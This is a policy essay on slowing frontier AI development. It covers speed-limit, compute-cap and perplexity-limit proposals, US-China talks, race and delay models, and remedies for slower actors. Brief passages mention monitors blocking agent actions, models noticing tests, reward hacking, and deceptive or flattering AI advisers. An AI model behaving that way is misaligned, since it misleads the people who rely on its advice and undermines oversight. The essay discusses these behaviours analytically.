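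Companies that agree to slow development together may break antitrust law, because they are competitors jointly deciding to produce less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would remove the antitrust risk.

### Speed limits and a ceiling

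In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) moved from a general plan to an outline for legislation. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks the industry must slow down enough to steer. Two of the outline's five principles concern speed.

The other three would give a regulator the information and power it needs. Companies would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Mathur notes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the regulator could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases.

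Amodei proposes limiting recursive self-improvement with a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The regulator could extend the period, and some safety and security work would be exempt. He compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Amodei's last principle is a limit on the frontier itself. A law could restrict the compute that companies use to raise capabilities, or forbid them to train or deploy models above certain levels of ability until they had matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second method and would let the regulator set the levels and decide which companies are close enough to the frontier for the rules to apply.

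Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement on the same day. They want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and the limit would rise as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks of a new tier of capability before entering it. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay in the newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that Altman and Brockman specify no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Amodei is more specific, although he has not published a bill for his speed limit either.

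An earlier Anthropic draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress and which leaked in October, was much milder. It would have let the government stop a model only by persuading a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. That power might stop a dangerous model, but it would not let the government control the pace of AI development. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

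### What the companies have promised

Neither the July letter nor the two November statements legally bind any company to slow down. SB 53 is binding, but it requires only disclosure. The remaining commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic has made the most specific ones.

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei, the company's CEO, calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period. Anthropic has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January.

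Anthropic has used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following. Smaller research projects continue, so the company will make up part of the lost time.

Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already held Mythos back for four months earlier in the year. The six-week delay may do more to slow progress, even though it is shorter, because it postpones the training of a new model rather than a release.

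In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers per hour to 50 when he should stop. After reading the new essay, he thought 85 was a fairer figure than 50.

The arithmetic mostly supports him. Häggström assumes it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of full recursive self-improvement to the most dangerous levels of ability, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, but the net delay is only about six weeks if each model doubles the speed of research and people keep using the old one during the wait. With the same doubling, the 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would give a delay of about nine months, which is meaningful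 but less than the one or two years he hopes to gain for alignment research.

OpenAI has promised to admit embedded evaluators and to publish regular measurements of its progress. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and has asked other companies to make the same commitment. Outsiders could not easily tell when that commitment applied, because people may disagree about whether a company is about to lose control.

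### Measuring the research itself

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it. Anthropic proposed three measures in September, the first of which is the share of its AI research that Claude does. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This share comes close to measuring the feedback loop directly, and a regulator could in principle cap it at, say, half.

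Measuring the share of projects led by AI requires a definition of leading. If an AI chooses the experiments and a person approves each one, the AI could count as the leader or as an assistant. A legal limit on the share would give companies a reason to name a person as the leader of every project. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets, so two companies with the same share could be moving at very different speeds.

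Anthropic's second measurement covers supervision of more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running simultaneously on its internal platform. Its monitoring systems blocked one in every 47,000 decisions, or more than 20,000 out of over a billion. A low rate is encouraging if the monitors catch nearly everything and worrying if they miss a lot, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell which is true. Anthropic also tracks how it divides compute between safety and other research, the source of the 6% figure.

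### What a compute cap would miss

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, presents the company's own record of its progress since the first Claude model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models were the most capable in the world when they were released.

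Many of these models could therefore fall below California's definition of a frontier model. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it warned that the threshold of 10^26 operations might leave out some powerful models, according to Mynavi News.

A fixed cap on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^26 operations will in three years achieve what would take 2.7 × 10^27 today. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the equivalent is 10^29. To hold capabilities level, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. After three years of yearly tripling, the cap would have to be about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which 3,700 H100 chips could perform in a month. With tenfold growth, it would have to be 10^23, which 100 chips could perform in a month, and inspectors would have to search for a single room of chips instead of a giant data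 center.

A cap on the compute used in each training run also leaves most research unrestricted. OpenAI, for example, seems to have used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments. Researchers, whether human or automated, use experiments to find the better algorithms that make such a cap obsolete. A cap on a company's total research compute would cover experiments, but inspectors would then have to know what every chip was doing, because chips that serve customers during the day could run experiments at night.

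Compute caps can still be useful because they limit the largest and most expensive models, and they are fairly easy to verify while those models need huge data centers. But if a government relied on a cap alone, capabilities could grow several times faster than it expected even if every company complied.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit prediction error

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested measuring what comes out of training instead of what goes in. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The measure, the logarithm of perplexity, is also called the pretraining loss:

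*loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)*

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more chips do, so measuring loss captures some of the progress that a compute cap misses.

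In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a limit to how low their models' loss can go. They would promise not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, then agree on the next limit. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI found transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and an upgraded model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

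The weakness of the proposal is that a model keeps learning after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for solving problems, which can make it far more capable while the measured loss stays the same. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
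| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to roughly a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, yet the loss barely changed. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

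The limit could even make models less safe. Kaplan warns that it might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals that nobody intended. In Anthropic's tests, models with more pretraining have tended to misbehave less. The company's automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan adds that larger models are better at noticing when they are being tested, so some of this improvement may not be real.

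Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its score would make it look harmless. They work at the AI Futures Project, which wants a long delay. They support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme but think other pacing proposals are better. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the test text and on how each company divides it into tokens.

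Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI is speeding up research. He would add embedded auditors and a wait before companies use a new model to build its successor. A company could still manipulate one of the measurements, but manipulating all of them consistently would be harder.

### Checking the companies' word

Any of these measurements could mislead a regulator who saw only released models. Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic has not released. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A limit that applied only at release would not yet have affected any of them.

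Outsiders have little way to check Anthropic's voluntary slowdown. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic has not said that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model did during them. The company also decides for itself whether a project counts as safety work, which is exempt, or capabilities work. There is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic also disclosed it to investors in October, in a document where a false statement could have legal consequences.

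Embedded evaluators could close much of this gap by reading the logs. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will have much effect unless failing one has consequences, and expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has not explained how the company would find this out. That matters because people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic recently expected that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, but Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, thought it already had.

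## Whether slowing down would protect the slower side

Limiting the speed of AI development might not help the people and countries it was meant to protect, even if every American company obeyed the limit. A rival not bound by it could take the lead, and people could die during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured. Some critics also expect a pause to make the later takeoff faster. Whether slowing down helps depends largely on what people do with the extra time and who controls the restart.

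### A race between two states

The usual objection to a pause is that someone less careful will carry on. After the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared in 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China." It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

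Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine this objection with a game between two states that both want superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system and ruins both sides. A state that pauses puts safety first, so it is less likely to win, but it causes no catastrophe if it does. Each state's expected payoff is

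*P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]*

Here s is the chance that the state's system would be safe (0.85 if it races, 1 if it pauses), and s′ is the chance that its rival's system would be safe. A safe victory is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing, and C is the harm from a catastrophe.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, so that each wins half the time if they make the same choice. In the paper's main example, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. If the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are as follows:

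| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is each state's better choice whatever its rival does, so both race, though both would be better off if neither did. When C is 5, each state wants to pause if the other pauses, but would rather race than pause alone. When C is 10, a state should pause even if its rival races, because joining the race would mostly add to a danger that threatens both.

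Self-interest therefore favors a joint moratorium once C passes about 1.6, as long as each state trusts the other to keep to it. Above about 8.9, trust is no longer necessary. Both thresholds fall if losing is less bad, to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning.

An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides made the same choice. The leader should then pause once C passes about 1, even if its rival keeps racing, because it would probably still win. But the trailing state should keep racing until C reaches about 3.7, even if the leader has paused. Slower countries may therefore be the hardest to persuade, since a pause would leave them in second place.

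The model may make pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a pause removes all risk. It also has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would narrow the conditions for a moratorium. They argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement calling for a ban. Still, the game shows that racing is not always in a state's interest, even when its rival races.

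A leader could also slow down alone for a while. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no treaty and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), cites AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. By these estimates, the United States could stop for several months and still be ahead.

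A badly designed pause might do more harm than good. Bostrom warns that it could move research to less scrupulous developers, or into military programs that the rules exempt. Slower actors would then know even less about what was coming.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice in autumn 2026 but did not agree to slow it down. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI." Trump prefers "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the agreement is not specifically about machines smarter than people.

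Trump ruled out a slowdown, saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He estimated that the country led China by a year or more and said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind.

The warning channel may take time to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. One likely example is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. By mid-November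 the governments also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safety rules for AI, just after the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would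 work.

The warning channel could still prevent a war if it stopped one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It might also build some of the trust that a moratorium would need. But Trump's remarks fit the model poorly. He gave America's lead as a reason not to slow down, while in the model a confident leader should be the easier side to persuade. The model leaves out reasons for speed other than beating a rival, such as profits and economic growth. A president who doubts the danger would probably give those more weight.

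### Chips and ideas that pile up during a pause

A pause on training new models would not necessarily stop companies from buying chips or researchers from having ideas. When the pause ended, developers could use the accumulated chips and ideas all at once. Bostrom warns that this overhang could make the later takeoff more explosive, and that the world would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

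Gan's model can be used to estimate the size of the effect. It covers the period from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute for research doubles the speed of research. Suppose the developer pauses for a year at the start and then gives research its usual share of compute. Its compute would quadruple during the pause, so it would then finish the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18, and the one-year pause would delay the end by only about five months. People would have an extra year to prepare before the takeoff but seven fewer months to react during it.

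This result assumes that nobody controls the developer's speed after the pause. Gan proposes that the developer follow its original schedule exactly one year late. This would take only an eighth of its compute instead of half, and much of the rest could go to safety research. Limiting chip production would also reduce how much compute accumulates during the pause. The overhang is therefore a strong objection to a pause that simply expires, but a much weaker one to a pause with a controlled restart.

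During a pause, new ideas for algorithms might accumulate more slowly than chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that is right, a pause that covers experiments would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. But the model excludes the possibility of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is one of the main reasons people want a pause.

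### The case for faster software progress now

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest speeding up software progress today as one way to slow the fastest part of an intelligence explosion. If algorithms can improve only so much, progress made now leaves less for AI researchers to discover later. The explosion would begin sooner but reach the limits of available compute earlier. People would also have longer to use good AI advice before facing the hardest decisions.

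By one estimate, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation as a human to learn. If human efficiency were the limit, software could double in efficiency about 17 times. A tenfold improvement before AI took over the research would use up about three of those doublings and leave about 13. The intelligence explosion would then be shorter but still dangerous.

The argument is weaker if the limit is further away, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think algorithms could probably become far more efficient than the brain. Acting on it would also give slower actors less time before the explosion in exchange for more time during it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate. If AI is already speeding up AI research as much as METR believes, there may be little of the calm period left to use in this way.

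### People who die while waiting

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. Even a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone would then slightly increase average life expectancy, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Developers could also wait for the risk to fall, so this does not mean anyone should take such a gamble.

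In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, the best delay in years is

*(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

Here p is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. Bostrom sets the annual death rate at 2.5% before a successful launch (m₀) and 0.07% after it (m₁).

Suppose the starting risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best delay is then about eight months, when the risk has fallen to just under 19%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by nearly two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year. About four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel.

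With the same rate of safety progress, the best time to launch is always when the risk reaches 19%. If it starts at 50%, getting there takes more than nine years. Faster safety work makes it worth holding out for a much lower risk:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best time to launch | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
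| 1% | Risk below 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | Risk below 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | Risk below 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | Risk below 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It treats 40 remaining years of life as a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5%, per year. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With this lower rate, the best time to launch in the worked example is when the risk falls to about 6%, and the wait grows from eight months to more than ten years.

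Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and counting them changes the answer even more. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 times as much as the long lives that everyone now alive could have. With a starting risk of 20%, a 10% annual improvement and Bostrom's death rates, the best delay is about 55 years. That assumes safety work keeps improving at the same rate for half a century and that nothing else destroys humanity first. Other dangers could shorten the best delay considerably. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* takes them into account and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

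One reader complained that Bostrom's calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view and would not necessarily endorse that part on its own. That is a reasonable defense of the exercise, but it also means nobody should use the eight-month figure as a policy.

People on the slower side would want different delays. Bostrom notes that someone old, sick or very poor has less to lose from an early launch than someone young and comfortable. Häggström, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances because he fears that the race could kill him before he turns 65.

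The benefits might also reach poor people late. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it. In Bostrom's model, everyone gets the new medicine at once, so the model overstates how much a fast launch would help people who would have to wait years for treatment.

### What safety research could do with the time

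Slowing down does not by itself make AI safer. Gan points out that a dangerous model can cause a catastrophe in any month that it exists, so a slower takeoff adds months in which one could happen. If the danger is 1% a month and nobody learns how to reduce it, the total risk is about 17% over an 18-month takeoff and about 26% over a 30-month one.

Slowing down helps only if safety research lowers the danger faster than the extra months add to it. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. To keep the danger at about 1% a month, safety research would have to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. That would take about 17 months if a developer put all its compute into safety research.

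The schedule allows 30 months, which is the 18-month takeoff plus the year a rival would need to catch up. The plan therefore cannot work if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If its productivity is slightly above that minimum, doing safety research first would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers would get nothing from the developer for two years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so the figures mostly show how much the plan's success depends on it.

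In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give reasons for optimism about a slow takeoff. Safety researchers often have to guess what future systems will look like. In a slow takeoff they could study systems close to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. More people would also take the danger seriously, and the amount of safety work might grow hundreds of times over.

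Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful just before developers deploy a very capable system. They could then test that system directly and use it to help with safety research, so the first weeks or months might bring unusually fast progress. He also warns that if people pause too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause again when it matters.

A slower takeoff would also give competitors time to build their own systems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord aren't sure whether this is good overall. It would probably keep power more evenly balanced, and a single faulty AI system would be less likely to determine everyone's future. Slower countries would have more suppliers to choose from. But one reader replied that several competing powers might start an arms race. Any later agreement to slow down would also have more parties, and each could ruin it by cheating.

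Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should try to make the takeoff slow but focus today's safety research mainly on the possibility of a fast one. Many more researchers will join in later if the takeoff is slow, but if it is fast, most of the available safety research may be what was done beforehand.

### Smith's objection to the debate

Noah Smith thinks people worry too much about an intelligence explosion. In November 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that halving the pace of AI progress might delay an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but would not prevent it. Only a complete halt could do that, and he doesn't believe governments could impose one. Once the explosion began, AI would improve far too fast for human alignment researchers to keep up.

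He also doubts that an explosion would be much more dangerous than steady progress. AI's mathematical ability has leapt since 2023, for example, yet nobody counts that as an explosion. New technologies often spread suddenly even when they improve gradually, because businesses adopt them only once they become useful enough. A steady rise in AI's abilities could therefore disrupt one industry after another with little warning.

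This is a good argument against relying on pacing alone. People who could not keep up with a sudden takeoff might also fall behind in a steady one. But Smith undervalues a few extra years. In Gan's scenario, a single extra year allows a plan that might reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Smith also considers only a slowdown before the explosion. A 90-day waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes would still apply once the explosion had begun, and would limit developers to about four generations a year.

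*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes the opposite view from Smith. It argues that an explosion would differ in kind from the rapid but fairly steady progress of recent years, because AI could overtake human experts in most fields within months. It says governments should prepare now because they might have little time to act. Both views could be right, since governments may need plans for an explosion as well as for steadier change that leaves many people behind.

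### Who gains if the leaders stay ahead

A slowdown could benefit the leading companies, depending on how it worked. Suppose AI doubles in capability every six months and one company is six months behind the leader. If a rule halved everyone's speed, the second company would still be half as capable as the leader, and it would need a year instead of six months to reach the leader's present level. A fixed ceiling on capability would have the opposite effect, because the leader would have to stop there and the other company could catch up within months.

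The ceilings that Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed could therefore reduce their lead. But large companies with experienced safety teams might have the safeguards needed to go above those ceilings years before a start-up or a university did. Customers would then have fewer suppliers to choose from and might pay more.

The United States would gain more than any other country from a rule that preserved the current ranking, especially if US restrictions on China's access to chips continued. China would have little reason to accept it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leader could promise to share the benefits and power that superintelligence brought. A guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain should be better for the leader than an 80% chance of all of it. But the promise would be hard to make believable, because the leader would have less reason to keep it after winning.

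Countries with no frontier developer could gain from a slowdown too, because they would keep their bargaining power for longer. But they would also wait longer for better medicine and cheaper goods, and they might have no say in the rules.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, while other members promised never to acquire any. In return, the five promised to work toward disarmament, and the other members were to get help with civilian nuclear power. Most countries eventually joined, but India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Countries that are behind in AI might refuse an agreement to slow development for the same reason if it only protected the leading countries' position.

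## Ways to help slower actors keep up or keep a protected place

One way to narrow the gap is to slow the leaders. Slower actors could also decide faster, defend themselves better, enhance their own minds or get a share of what the leaders produce. If they still couldn't keep up, they would need a protected place where far more capable actors left them alone. Some of these remedies could begin within months, but others would take decades, longer than many takeoff forecasts allow.

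### Better advice and earlier decisions

The quickest remedy is to use AI to help people make decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build tools that check arguments in real time, forecast events better than human experts and tutor politicians on the most important issues. AI could also negotiate deals that people can't. For example, two governments might reach an agreement if each knew the other's military secrets, but neither will reveal its own. Each could instead give its secrets to an AI delegate, and the delegates would negotiate, report only the agreed terms and delete everything else.

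Companies could build early versions of many of these tools now, so the main delay may be in getting officials to use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments can change their security rules and train staff, but they have to do so before a crisis.

Even with excellent advice, people need time to make a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour limit would have led to a course "filled with far more risks." An AI adviser could have listed the options in seconds, but the president would still have needed time to understand them.

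An AI adviser is also hard to rely on if people can't check its work. It might tell a minister what the minister wants to hear, or it might have goals of its own. One solution is to test the system on forecasts and mathematics, where people can eventually see whether it was right, and trust it on harder questions if it does well. This is a good way to find an incompetent adviser, but it is much less likely to catch a deceptive one, which could be right for years and then mislead people on one important decision.

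Asking several AI advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers each give bad advice on 10% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong on 0.1% of questions. If they learned the same errors from the same training data, all three are wrong on 10%.

People may also reject good advice from an AI. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. An AI could use the same skill to spread false beliefs, which gives people a reason not to listen to it at all.

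Rules agreed in advance, like the futures exchange's five-second pause, avoid some of these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger point for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that emergency measures could begin without a new debate. There may not be long to agree on a trigger point, since Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, by the company's somewhat different measure. Such rules also work only for dangers that somebody foresaw.

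### Defense first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that people speed up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He calls this d/acc, with the "d" standing for defensive and decentralized, among other things. According to Bitcoinist, he thinks an AI could take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague or making people distrust one another, and he wants defenses against all three. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) pointed to progress on open-source vaccines and growing interest in healthy indoor air.

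Clean air shows why this approach suits slower actors. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others, mostly indoors. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection alone would add nearly six million. If filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps prevented 70% of infections, each person would infect only 0.9 others, and the tenth round would add about 35 cases. The filters and lamps work whether or not anyone has noticed the outbreak, so slow reactions matter much less.

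Installing physical defenses in the world's schools, offices and trains would take years, so the work would have to start well before a takeoff. Software defenses can spread faster, although hospitals and power companies are often slow to install updates.

In some areas, defense may be harder than attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm of drones currently costs much less than protection against one. Some defenses also threaten other countries. A country with an effective missile shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might strike before it finished the shield. Defensive technologies such as air filters and secure computers also wouldn't help workers who lose their jobs to machines.

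### Faster and smarter people

A more ambitious remedy is to improve people themselves, for example with brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a machine. In 2023, a woman who had lost her speech to a nerve disease used one to communicate at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation. Later devices may well be faster than speech. But if Zheng and Meister are right that people think at about 10 bits per second, a better connection would not remove the limit, which is inside the brain. If the computer did the extra thinking, the user would again depend on advice they couldn't check, this time from a machine connected to their brain.

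Genetic enhancement would change the brain itself. The geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that, with the methods available in 2019, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by only about 2.5 points. Editing many genes at once might eventually raise IQ much more, though nobody knows what else it would change.

The bigger problem is that children take a long time to grow up. A child conceived in December 2026 would be born in September 2027. In the fastest of the earlier examples, AI software is a thousand times better by early 2029, when the child would be about 18 months old. In the slowest, AI software reaches that level in about 2050, when the child would be 22 and perhaps starting a research career. If this generation designed further improvements, the children who received them would need another two decades to grow up.

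*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on If Anyone Builds It, a companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says humans can't realistically be enhanced enough to compete with superintelligence. It suggests that people could instead stop developing AI, enhance human intelligence and let the smarter humans decide what to do next. That would probably require a pause of at least 20 years, longer than the delay to 2040 that the AI Futures Project proposes.

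Brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer, would remove the biological limit on how fast people can think. Researchers are a long way from this. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map does not show everything needed to make a brain work. AI could speed up the research, but emulations would then arrive during the takeoff, too late to help people prepare for it.

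Emulations could also leave biological people behind. An emulation running 50 times as fast as a brain would complete a 40-year career in under ten months, while the person who had been scanned would be no faster than before. An owner could also make a thousand copies of the best worker. The economist Robin Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that emulations would disrupt society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or even the farming revolution. Emulations might start with human memories and affections, but they could still take people's jobs.

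### Sharing models, chips and profits

The leaders could instead share what they have. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. They also want many people to have access to advanced AI, but not to dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons.

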